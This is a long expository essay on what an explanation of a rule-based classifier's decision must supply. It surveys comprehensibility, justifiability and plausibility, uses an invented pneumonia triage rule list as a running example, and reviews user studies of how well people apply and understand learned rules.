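# What an explanation of a rule-based classifier's decision must supply: comprehensibility, argument or cause

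## Rule-based classifiers and what there is to explain

A rule-based classifier sorts cases into categories using if-then rules that a person can read. Researchers have trained such classifiers to predict strokes in heart patients and reoffending among criminal defendants, hoping that doctors and judges could see how the rules produced a prediction.

Many of these researchers hold that readable rules are also enough for explanation. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) write in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* that one of their rule lists "provides an explanation for each prediction". Philosophers of science have usually asked for something more specific: an argument of a certain form, a cause, or an answer to what a particular person wanted to know. Whether a few readable rules can meet those demands, or need to, depends partly on which fact needs explaining,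 and there are several such facts about even a tiny classifier.

### Classifiers and decision functions

A feature is a recorded property of a case, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A classifier uses a case's feature values to assign it one label from a fixed set, such as "high risk" or "low risk". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) give the standard formal version in *No silver bullet*. Each feature *i* has a domain Dᵢ of possible values. The feature space F = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ contains every combination of values that the *m* features can take. The decision function κ: F → K maps each combination to one label in the finite set K.

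The decision function covers every possible combination of input values, including ones no real patient has ever shown. It does not specify how the label is produced, so two procedures can differ in every step and still have the same decision function if they return the same label for every input.

Most classifiers today are produced by training, which involves another kind of function, called a learner. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner as a function that takes a dataset of past cases with their true labels and returns a classifier, such as one that maps patients to labels.

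### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) defines a rule list as an ordered series of K rules of the form "if p, then q", where p is a condition that is true or false of a case and q is a label, followed by a default rule whose condition is always true. The case gets the label of the first rule whose condition is true of it. The paper's algorithm, CORELS, found this list for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years: If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict yes. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes. Otherwise, predict no.

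In such a list, "otherwise" means that a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers. Letham and colleagues illustrate their method with passengers on the Titanic: adult men had a 21% chance of survival; otherwise, third-class passengers had 44%; otherwise, first-class passengers had 96%; everyone else had 88%. They explain the second rule by writing that a passenger was less likely to survive than not because he or she was in third class. But the 44% applies only to women and children in third class, since the first rule has already removed the men. Guidotti and colleagues point out that readers can't interpret a rule in an ordered list independently of the rules before it, and that this may make ordered lists harder to interpret than unordered rules.

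Unlike a rule list, a rule set has no order. In the version that Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, all the rules lead to the same label, so a case is positive if it satisfies at least one of them and negative if it satisfies none. If the rules carry different labels, two that conflict may apply to the same case, and then, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev observe, the set does not define a function. Without a default rule, there may also be cases to which no rule applies. A list has neither problem, because the order settles conflicts and the default rule covers any remaining cases.

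A decision tree starts at a single node, the root. Each internal node tests a feature, each branch represents one result of the test, and each leaf carries a label. Every case follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) treats that path, read as conditions joined by "and", as the explanation of the decision at the leaf.

These forms largely translate into one another. Angelino and colleagues note that every rule list is a decision tree, and every tree can be rewritten as an equivalent list. Trees can also be converted into rule sets. According to *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), converting a tree of depth L takes at most 2^(L−1) rules of length L, but many rule sets of that size have no equivalent tree of depth L. Vidal and Ferry report no consensus on what makes a model interpretable,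 but fairly general agreement that small rule-based models and small trees are comprehensible, meaning roughly that people can apply them correctly to new cases.

### Rules that make up a model and rules that describe one

In the cases so far, the rules are the classifier, which computes a label by going through them. But researchers also produce rules after the fact to describe a classifier that works in some other, more opaque way (a "black box").

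*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of this kind, LORE, which explains an opaque classifier's decision on a single case. A genetic algorithm generates artificial cases that resemble the real one, the opaque classifier labels them, and LORE fits a small decision tree to those labels. The real case's path through this tree becomes the explanatory rule. In the paper's example, an applicant aged 22 with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. LORE explains the denial with the rule that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are denied. It also gives counterfactual rules, which state what would reverse the decision, such as having both a job as a clerk and a car. These rules look like lines from a rule list, but the lender's own classifier may contain no such rules.

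The usual test for a rule like this is fidelity, the share of cases in which the descriptive rules agree with the opaque classifier (accuracy is agreement with the true labels). Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high fidelity is not enough. Suppose an opaque model predicts arrests from age and criminal history and has no access to race. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin has seen, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race. That rule would give a false account of how the first model computes its predictions. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, when they fitted a race-dependent model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries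 of predictions" than explanations.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make the same distinction. Their glossary defines an interpretable model as one that provides its own explanations, which are faithful to what it computes, whereas explainable AI relies on a second, approximate model or on estimates of how much each variable matters. Fidelity is therefore not a concern for a rule-based classifier. If an explanation that gives all the rules still lacks something, it must lack something other than fidelity.

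### A pneumonia triage list

Suppose a hospital sorts pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, using three yes-or-no features: whether the patient has asthma, whether the patient is 65 or over, and whether the patient has low blood pressure. The classifier is this rule list:

- Rule 1: if the patient has asthma, low risk.
- Rule 2: otherwise, if the patient is 65 or over and has low blood pressure, high risk.
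- Rule 3: otherwise, low risk.

The list is invented, but the odd-looking asthma rule copies a pattern that researchers found in hospital records. Three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 possible inputs, few enough to write out the whole decision function.

| Asthma | 65 or over | Low blood pressure | Rule that applies | Label | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | low | A |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | low | |
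| yes | no | yes | 1 | low | D |
| yes | no | no | 1 | low | |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | **high** | C |
| no | yes | no | 3 | low | |
| no | no | yes | 3 | low | B |
| no | no | no | 3 | low | |

Only one of the eight possible inputs gets "high". The same function can therefore be written as a rule set with a single rule, which assigns high risk if the patient has no asthma, is 65 or over and has low blood pressure, and low risk otherwise. It can also be written as a tree with four leaves that tests asthma first, then age, then blood pressure. The list, the rule set and the tree agree on every patient but look different. Rule 2 of the list doesn't mention asthma, because Rule 1 already covers patients who have it, so someone who read Rule 2 alone would misclassify some patients.

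Four patients, all with low blood pressure, are the test cases. Patient A has asthma, is over 65, and gets "low" from Rule 1. Patient B has no asthma, is under 65, and gets "low" from Rule 3. Patient C has no asthma, is over 65, and gets "high" from Rule 2. Patient D has asthma, is under 65, and gets "low" from Rule 1. A and C differ only in asthma, and B and C only in age.

### Which fact needs explaining

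Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. An account of explanation must also specify the link between them (Freiesleben and König, 2023, *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*). The question "Why is C high risk?" can have at least four different explananda.

A request for explanation may concern a single output, such as why the classifier returned "high" for C, or the whole decision function, which determines how it sorts patients in general. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez distinguishes the two and adds that most theories of explanation in the philosophy of science deal with individual facts or events, while a trained model covers any number of inputs and so is more like a law of nature. A theory that handles C's label may therefore not help explain the function as a whole. With eight inputs the practical gap is small, since anyone who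 has the table can look up C's row, but it grows quickly with the number of features.

One can also ask why training produced this function and not another. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) distinguish transparency about the training algorithm from transparency about the model or its parts. The explanation here includes the data and the learner's objective. CORELS, for instance, looks for the rule list that minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty λ for each rule. Rudin explains that when λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

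Suppose CORELS had produced the triage list from records of who lived and who died. Deleting Rule 1 would change the label for only one of the eight inputs, the one that patient A represents, because all other patients with asthma would get "low" from Rule 3 anyway. So at λ = 0.01, CORELS would have included Rule 1 only if patients like A who lived outnumbered patients like A who died by at least 1% of all the records. The list also depends on the pool of candidate conditions. Letham and colleagues drew theirs from a procedure that yields combinations such as "diabetes and heart disease" but no negations such as "not diabetes". With a pool like that, no learner could have found the shorter version that begins with "no asthma". The result may also be partly luck, since Vidal and Ferry stress that many models often perform almost equally well while relying on different features.

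The remaining thing to explain is why patients like C tend to die of pneumonia and patients like A tend to survive it. The answer depends on bodies and hospitals, not on the classifier. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) draws the same distinction for loans. The relations between a model's inputs and its loan decisions are correct by definition as a description of the model, but they need not match what makes people default. Angelino and colleagues likewise warn that the rule lists CORELS produces are no basis for policy, because they are predictive models and not causal ones.

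The labels are one reason it is easy to confuse a classifier's output with the patient's outcome. "Low risk" sounds like a medical fact about patient A, but it is first of all what a procedure returned. "Because A has asthma" is a natural answer to why the list returned "low", but it would be a very surprising explanation of why A is likely to live. And if patient C recovers, the label "high" still has the same explanation, although there is no death to explain.

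Whether the hospital was right to treat C as high risk is a separate question from these four. Answering it requires a justification, meaning good reasons for the decision, which Freiesleben and König distinguish from the actual reasons for it.

### What an answer might look like

People who agree on what to explain, such as the label "high" for patient C, still disagree about what sort of thing would explain it. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* defines its subject in two different ways, as how well a human can understand the cause of a decision and as how consistently a human can predict the model's result. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) reports that other work frames explanations as causal information, as non-causal explanations and as deductive arguments. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's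 mental model, the working picture that the person already has. For the triage list, four candidates are worth considering.

- A function one can follow: whoever can work out from the list which label C gets, and which label any other patient gets, already has the explanation.
- An argument: the explanation is a deduction of C's label from the rules together with C's recorded features, in the spirit of the deductive-nomological account, on which to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions.
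- A cause: the explanation has to pick out something about C, or about the classifier, whose alteration would have altered the label.
- An answer fitted to the asker: a nurse who has just seen A get "low" needs to hear that C has no asthma, and a nurse who has just seen B get "low" needs to hear that C is over 65.

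## Comprehensibility of the decision function

Machine learning researchers have mostly adopted one of the four candidates, a decision function that a person can follow. Few of them argued for it as a theory of explanation. It grew out of some forty years of work on the related question of whether people can read and use what a program has learned.

### From readable output to explained decisions

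In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of programs that infer general rules from examples, proposed what later authors call the comprehensibility postulate. Its central requirement, quoted in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), is that the descriptions such a program produces should resemble the way people represent knowledge. Michalski thought this crucial, but the requirement concerns the form of the output, so a program can meet it even if no one understands the descriptions.

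In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the strictest of which includes human understanding. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets them out, weak machine learning only requires predictions that improve with more data. Strong machine learning also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbolic form. Ultra-strong machine learning requires that people who receive the result understand it and then perform better than people who study only the training data. The triage list meets the strong criterion because it is in symbolic form. To show that it meets the ultra-strong criterion, the hospital would have to give the list to some nurses and the raw patient records to others, and find that the nurses with the list did better on new patients.

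*The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (Kodratoff, 1994) reports that almost the only thing industrial applications of machine learning had in common was that users demanded results they could comprehend. Some applications needed very simple algorithms and others the most complex ones, and some had very noisy data while others allowed no noise. Kodratoff wrote, "The problem is that we do not understand comprehensibility!", and proposed that researchers stop avoiding the problem and define it as a research topic.

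Many researchers had been using simplicity as a stand-in for comprehensibility. *Comprehensibility Improvement of Tabular Knowledge Bases* (1993) had already pointed out that this isn't enough, because even in its simplest form a concept has several equivalent descriptions, some easier to comprehend than others. In a 2013 review of five types of classification model, Freitas also warned against using size as the only measure. By then "interpretability" had become another word for comprehensibility, and Freitas used the two interchangeably.

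Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tried to separate the different meanings of "interpretability". A model is simulatable, in one of these senses, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes this from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, and from algorithmic transparency, which concerns the learning algorithm (for example, whether training provably converges to a unique solution). Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that the vagueness matters little. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree fails the test however "reasonable" is defined, and may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so Lipton denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically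 interpretable.

The step from "comprehensible" to "explained" is clearest in Rudin (2019). Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation of a model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. The argument is aimed at opaque models, for which any separate explanation simple enough to read must be wrong somewhere. It also implies that a model simple enough to read is already its own complete explanation. Rudin means an explanation of how the model works, not of how the world works. But Rudin doesn't define interpretability in general and thinks no all-purpose definition is possible. Limiting a model to a few conditions often helps, since people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. In other domains, the useful constraint might be that the predicted risk never falls as some variable rises.

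Requiring models that a person can step through may not limit them to what people could have worked out unaided. One suggestion in the discussion of *One way to think about ML transparency* is that training might find a radically simple way to model the data that nobody had noticed but anyone could then follow. Rudin gives an example that comes close. CORELS found a three-rule list that looks like a rule of thumb but predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

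Computer scientists often use "explainable" as a synonym of "interpretable". Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, recommend that philosophers adopt this usage and define both words in terms of understanding. Others hold that even an opaque network has an explanation, just one that is hard to understand.

Current work still uses the words in these ways, but the tests behind them vary in how demanding they are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. It limits the depth of decision trees to meet this definition, in place of testing people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) follows Michie in treating explanation as an empirical question, which researchers settle by checking whether people can use a hypothesis correctly. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*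 (2025) applies Michie's idea to explanations written by large language models, and reports that these explanations are not yet sufficient to teach people an active learning strategy.

### Comprehensible, justifiable, plausible

The most exact definition of comprehensibility comes from Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, who in 2018 tested people on rules that a program had learned. As Fürnkranz and colleagues state it, a model m₁ is more comprehensible than a model m₂ for a given task if a person makes fewer mistakes applying m₁ than applying m₂ to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain.

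A mistake here means giving a different label from the model's, whether or not the model's label is true. If the triage list labels patient A "low", a nurse who answers "low" has applied it correctly, even if A dies the next day. The definition compares models but sets no threshold, so ranking one rule list above another doesn't imply that either is comprehensible enough for a hospital.

When the cases are drawn at random, a person can score well while misunderstanding how the rules fit together. Suppose a nurse overlooks the word "otherwise" and takes Rule 2 to cover everyone who is 65 or over with low blood pressure. The nurse will mislabel only patients like A, who also have asthma. If they make up one patient in a hundred, the nurse's error rate is 1%, which by this measure counts as comprehending the list very well.

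A classifier that labels everybody "low risk" would score even higher on comprehensibility, since nobody could misapply it. Fürnkranz and colleagues use such default models to argue that comprehensibility is only one of the things people want from a model, and they define two others.

Justifiability is fit with the user's prior knowledge, so m₁ is more justifiable than m₂ if it violates fewer of the constraints that knowledge imposes. A doctor would expect a lung disease never to make pneumonia less dangerous. The triage list violates this constraint because A and C differ only in that A has asthma, and A gets the lower risk. Deleting Rule 1 would make the list shorter, at least as easy to apply, and more justifiable, but the list might then fit the hospital's records less well. Justifiability is not the same as justification, because the doctor's expectation could be wrong about these patients.

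m₁ is more plausible than m₂ if a user is more likely to accept it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of rules for predicting how good life is in a city. One rule predicts a high quality of living for cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics. Another predicts it for cities where musicians have made records and at least 22 companies or organisations are based. Both are easy to apply and neither contradicts what people know about cities, but users rated the Olympic rule highly and the other one poorly. Crowdsourcing experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues also found no strong preference for short rules, so a rule's length alone doesn't determine its plausibility.

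The same paper arranges these notions on three levels. Syntactic interpretability is whether people can comprehend what the model encodes, as they would a textbook definition. Epistemic interpretability is whether the model agrees with existing domain knowledge. Pragmatic interpretability is whether it serves its intended purpose. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones is highly interpretable syntactically, since a child could apply it without error. It fails on the epistemic level because it fits nothing known about weather. A model that predicts roughly today's temperature for tomorrow meets both standards, but may still not satisfy someone who wants the forecast explained. Each level presupposes the one before it, since nobody can check a model against prior knowledge without first comprehending it.

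How much the weather rule counts against comprehensibility depends on what is being explained. If a program uses the rule, "because the 15th is an odd-numbered day" is a true and complete answer to why it predicted a warmer 15th, though it is absurd as an explanation of the weather. Those who equate explanation with comprehensibility can accept this if they limit their claim to the program's output. The position of Fürnkranz and colleagues is more awkward for them. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt the error-rate definition, but they put explainability on the epistemic level, next to justifiability, because, they argue, explaining a process takes a deeper understanding of why it works as it does. They therefore do not think that comprehending a model is enough to explain it.

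### Two ways of grasping a function

Comprehensibility may itself be more than one thing. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines what models that nearly everyone calls interpretable have in common. Räz deliberately sets aside how training produced the model, whether it fits the world, and, as far as possible, the steps by which it computes. The focus is on "functional interpretability", the degree to which a person grasps the whole function from inputs to outputs.

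Räz compares linear models with decision trees, in versions that return a number and not a label. A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ,

where each weight wᵢ gives the strength of one input. The contributions add up without affecting one another, and the same change in an input produces the same change in the output wherever one starts. A person who knows how the function behaves around one point therefore knows how it behaves everywhere.

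A decision tree divides the space of inputs into regions R₁, …, Rₘ and returns a constant cᵢ in each:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where I is 1 if x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. Behaviour in one region tells a person nothing about any other. To grasp the function, one starts with the division as a whole, which the tree diagram displays as a series of yes-or-no splits, and then looks up the value for each region. Räz finds no mathematical property that would account for both cases. Small trees are in general not linear, continuous or monotone, and the only functions that belong to both families are the constant ones.

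The triage function can be written as either a list or a score. In the score, a patient gets one point for being 65 or over and one for low blood pressure, loses one for asthma, and is labelled "high" if the total is at least 2. C scores 2, A and B score 1, D scores 0, and all eight inputs get the same labels as before. Asthma always subtracts one point in the score, whatever the patient's age, whereas in the list it determines whether age matters at all. A nurse could know either version by heart without realizing that it agrees with the other on every patient.

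Räz identifies four dimensions of interpretability, which falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model grows, as the effects of single variables become less linear, and as more variables interact. These dimensions can conflict. Even a fairly small tree may involve interactions among many variables and still be easy to follow, because the interactions consist of simple yes-or-no decisions. Räz therefore doubts that one number could express how interpretable a model is. Lipton had suspected that the term is ill-defined. Räz thinks the variety of dimensions is harmless and compares it to mathematical proof, where different propositions need different methods and people can still check whether a given proof works.

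That seems right, though incomplete, and it means that people comprehend a function through some description of it. The list and the points score describe the same decision function, but a person may find one easy to understand and the other hard.

### A straight line written as rules

Rules can make a simple decision function hard to understand. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, note that people tend to think of decision trees and rule learners as explainable, but give an example in which a tree obscures a very simple concept. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether one number, y, is greater than another, x, as it would if a hospital wanted to flag patients whose pulse exceeds their upper blood pressure reading. On a graph, the boundary between the labels is the diagonal line y = x. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a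 time, with questions such as "is x below 0.4?", and each test splits the graph along a vertical or horizontal line, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. According to Sheh and Monteath, the resulting mass of if-then-else rules is about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

It is easy to calculate how many rules this takes. Let x and y run from 0 to 1, with all combinations equally likely. Divide the range of x into n equal strips, and in each strip let the tree test whether y is above the height that the diagonal reaches in the middle of the strip. The tree then mislabels two small triangles per strip, each with an area of 1/(8n²), so the total error is

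n × 2 × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n).

An error of 1% requires 25 strips, and since each strip has two labels, the tree has 50 leaves. An error of 0.1% requires 500 leaves, and no finite tree gets the boundary exactly right.

Following one case through the 50-leaf tree is still fairly easy. If the splits are balanced, it takes at most five tests to find the right strip and one more to check y. Lipton observes that simulatability may therefore come in two kinds, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction. A careful person with the tree on paper could label many cases correctly and never notice that the tree amounts to comparing y with x. This person comprehends the tree fairly well by the error-rate definition, but comprehends almost none of it by Räz's standard, which concerns the function as a whole.

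The remedy is to give the tree a better feature, since a single test would be enough if the data included the difference y − x. Belle (2019), in *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, cautions more generally that the vocabulary of interpretable classifiers may not match the terms in which users think about the problem. Räz adds that a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly, however complicated the pattern, and so restricts the claim of interpretability to small trees. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learners given rules outside what psychologists would call their cognitive window performed worse than learners with no help.

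### The argument for stopping at comprehensibility

Researchers seldom spell out why a comprehensible function should be all that an explanation requires. The reasoning seems to need three premises:

1. The decision function contains everything that fixes the output.
2. Whoever comprehends the function can derive each output and say what would change it.
3. Nobody can ask anything more of an explanation of the system's decision.

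Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. The function κ and C's three recorded values determine the label "high", and no other fact about C, the hospital or the training data could change it. Patients with the same recorded values get the same label, however else they differ. This holds for neural networks as well as rule lists.

One objection to this view is that a question about C's label may concern something the function leaves out. The function leaves out the steps that lead to a label. B's "low" comes from Rule 3 in the rule list, but in the equivalent rule set it comes from B's failure to satisfy the only rule. The function also leaves out how the input values were recorded. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error. For a form with three entries, the figure is about 3%. If C is 56 and a clerk typed 65,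 the function accounts for the label "high", but C's family would want to know about the clerk's mistake. A defender can fairly answer that the mistake explains the input and not how the classifier handled it, but this makes "the system's decision" narrower than what many people mean when they ask about a decision.

Premise 2 introduces a person, and it clearly holds for the triage list. A nurse who has grasped the list can work out that C gets "high". The nurse can also apply it to altered versions of C and find that asthma, a lower age or the absence of low blood pressure would each have led to "low". For D, no single alteration changes the label, so the nurse would have to both remove the asthma and raise the age. In one philosophical proposal that Räz draws on, the mark of grasping a model is this ability to manipulate a representation of it and infer what would happen if things were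 different.

Premise 2, unlike premise 1, is true only for some ways of writing the function. The 50-leaf tree shows that writing it as rules doesn't guarantee that premise 2 holds. The argument therefore needs experimental evidence that the people who use a particular list can do what premise 2 claims. Experiments that count labelling mistakes test only half of that claim. Getting one patient's label right takes one pass through the list, but finding out what would change the label may take many. A patient with three yes-or-no features has seven altered versions, and a patient with twenty has 1,048,575. With short rules, people can skip most of that checking, but only if they see which alterations the rules make irrelevant.

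The argument depends mostly on premise 3. This premise concerns only the system's decision, so it does not matter that the triage list cannot explain why pneumonia kills people or whether C deserves a bed. A defender can say that, for the decision itself, the function already contains what the rival accounts of explanation require. Someone who wants an argument can deduce the label from the rules and C's features, and someone who wants a cause can change a feature and see whether the label changes. A nurse who wonders why C was treated differently from A can compare two rows of the table. On this view, the philosophers have described different uses of the same information, and a person who comprehends the function has all of it.

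The conceptual objection is that having the materials for an explanation may not amount to having the explanation. Belle distinguishes an interpretable model, whose computation an expert can understand in principle, from obtaining an explanation. According to the social scientists and philosophers Belle reports, an explanation should show why this happened rather than that, include only what is relevant, and take account of what the asker already knows. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* similarly claims that something counts as an explanation only if it explains something to the user. A defender might reply that all this concerns delivery, and that anyone who comprehends the table can pick out the right two rows.

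Patient D makes the reply harder to accept. D has asthma, so Rule 1 applies and the list returns "low". Asthma is the only condition in Rule 1, and it alone guarantees the label. Yet without asthma, D would have had the same features as B and would still have got "low", from Rule 3. Two nurses could know all eight rows by heart, apply the list without mistakes, agree on what every alteration would do, and still disagree about whether D got "low" because of the asthma.

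## Whether people understand the rules they can read

The argument that an explanation need only be comprehensible assumes that people who understand a rule list can work out how it labels any case and say what would change that label. Researchers have tested both abilities. They have also asked which rules people prefer and checked whether people notice when a model is wrong. All four are often called interpretability, but people can do well on one and badly on another, and only the first two test the assumption.

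### Applying rules to new cases

Some of the best evidence that readable rules help comes from two experiments that Muggleton and colleagues published in 2018. In one, 43 cognitive science students with a background in logic and programming worked on an invented chemistry problem. The hidden concept had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y", though the problem didn't mention families. About half the students first tried to find the concept from examples. Only one succeeded, and the other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing four rules that a program had learned, those 21 averaged 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find the concept, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

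People did much better with the rules than with the data alone, which meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. But students who had seen all four rules still got 25% to 38% of the questions wrong.

In the other experiment, 78 students answered seven questions about each of several rule sets and had to name the relation each set defined. For "grandfather", only 28 gave a correct name. The 46 who gave a wrong name averaged 5.15 out of 7 on the questions, compared with 6.68 for those who named it correctly. So people can apply rules fairly well without recognising what the rules define, just as someone could follow the 50-leaf tree without noticing that it compares two numbers.

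Layout also affects how well people understand rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared these three formats in credit scoring. Muggleton and colleagues report that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and also preferred them. A nurse might therefore do better with the eight-row triage table than with the three rules. Muggleton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared rule sets with rule lists. With rule sets, people answered questions faster and more accurately, and were three times as accurate at describing a class in words. This supports the worry that "otherwise" makes a list harder to read.

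Larger models are usually harder to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Huysmans's participants made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident with larger models, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people could use them. But that paper and an earlier one from the same group, *Comprehensibility of classification trees survey design validation* (2014), both warn, as Freitas does, against using size as the only measure.

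Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tried to find out which kinds of complexity make rules hard to understand. They wrote rule sets for recommending meals and medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly by removing those who failed the practice questions. The rule sets varied in how many lines they had, how many new concepts they introduced, and how often they repeated the same conditions. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. Repeated conditions made no significant difference.

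None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and had already removed many who found the task hard.

Giving a recurring combination of conditions its own name can shorten a long set of rules, but it doesn't reliably make them easier to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that such names should help. Their example is checking whether the number of true features, out of five, is odd or even, which takes 16 rules without intermediate concepts but only 8 with them. Yet Lage and colleagues unexpectedly found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named the combination than when they spelled it out each time. Muggleton and colleagues had found only a marginal benefit from adding the concept "parent", and only for "great-grandparent", where it cuts eight rules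 to three.

### Rules that made people worse

Ai and colleagues, including Muggleton, found that learned rules can also do harm. They first ran three trials of noughts and crosses, with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, and saw no consistent effect. They suspected that many of the adults already played too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources so people would not recognise it.

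The main comparison involved 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test, split into two groups of 29. Everyone practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. Afterwards this group did better than the other in positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028), no better in those that could be won in one, and worse in those that took three (p = 0.005).

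Ai and colleagues explain this with two limits, which together form the "cognitive window". One limit concerns learning the rule. They assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, and that the search fails if there are too many. With *m* rule templates, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions per clause, the number of possible programs with *n* clauses is

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n).

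In the island game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so there are 32ⁿ possible programs with n clauses. That gives 1,024 programs with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out. When describing their strategies in writing, the online workers rarely got beyond two clauses, and a small group of students rarely got beyond four.

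The other limit is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. The two-move rule meets this condition because players can look for a move that leaves them with two threats to win and the opponent with none, instead of looking ahead. The one-move rule saves no work because following it just means finding a winning move, which players would have done anyway.

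This account fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same experiment they use those limits to explain. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps both limits and adds a further factor, the order in which people learn concepts. The finding of harm is also narrower than it seems, because the players had to learn a strategy and then use it without the explanations, whereas a nurse can keep the triage list on the wall.

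### Predicting what a change would do

Lage and colleagues also tested the second half of the assumption. In one task, people saw the rules and a case and had to say what the system would recommend. In another, they also saw a recommendation and had to say whether a given change to one fact about the case would affect the recommendation's correctness.

People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer the question about the change. Their odds of answering correctly were also lower in all six experiments, by 31% to 82%, even though this question had only two possible answers and a guess would be right about half the time. Lage and colleagues think people first worked out the original answer and then went through the rules again with the change.

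Even this was easier than what the assumption requires. In these experiments the researchers supplied the change, and it always moved the case to a different line of the rules. To say what would change a label, a person has to find the change themselves, and for a patient like D they have to find a combination of two changes.

How well people understand a system may also depend on which question an explanation answers. Muggleton and colleagues describe a study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) of systems that adapt to their surroundings. Explanations of why the system did something improved people's understanding and trust. Explanations of why it did not do something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

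Of the four things researchers have measured, people's ability to predict the effect of a change is the most relevant to explanation, because citing a cause and answering a nurse's question about two patients both require knowing what made the difference. People who can read a list as short as the triage list probably understand it. For longer lists, a hospital would have to test its own staff, and questions about labels alone wouldn't be enough.

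### Preferring a rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rules people find plausible. Across five experiments they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The experiment on rule length used 1,002 of these judgments. Each participant saw a short rule and a long one that covered about the same number of cases, and said which seemed more plausible and how strongly they thought so. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and a positive number means people found longer rules more plausible.

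| What the rules predict | Judgments | Correlation with length | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 408 | 0.05 | not tested |
| Quality of living in a city | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | not tested |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Only the correlations for cities and mushrooms in the third column, and the one for mushrooms in the last, differ significantly from zero. So people had no general preference for short rules, and in two domains they preferred long ones.

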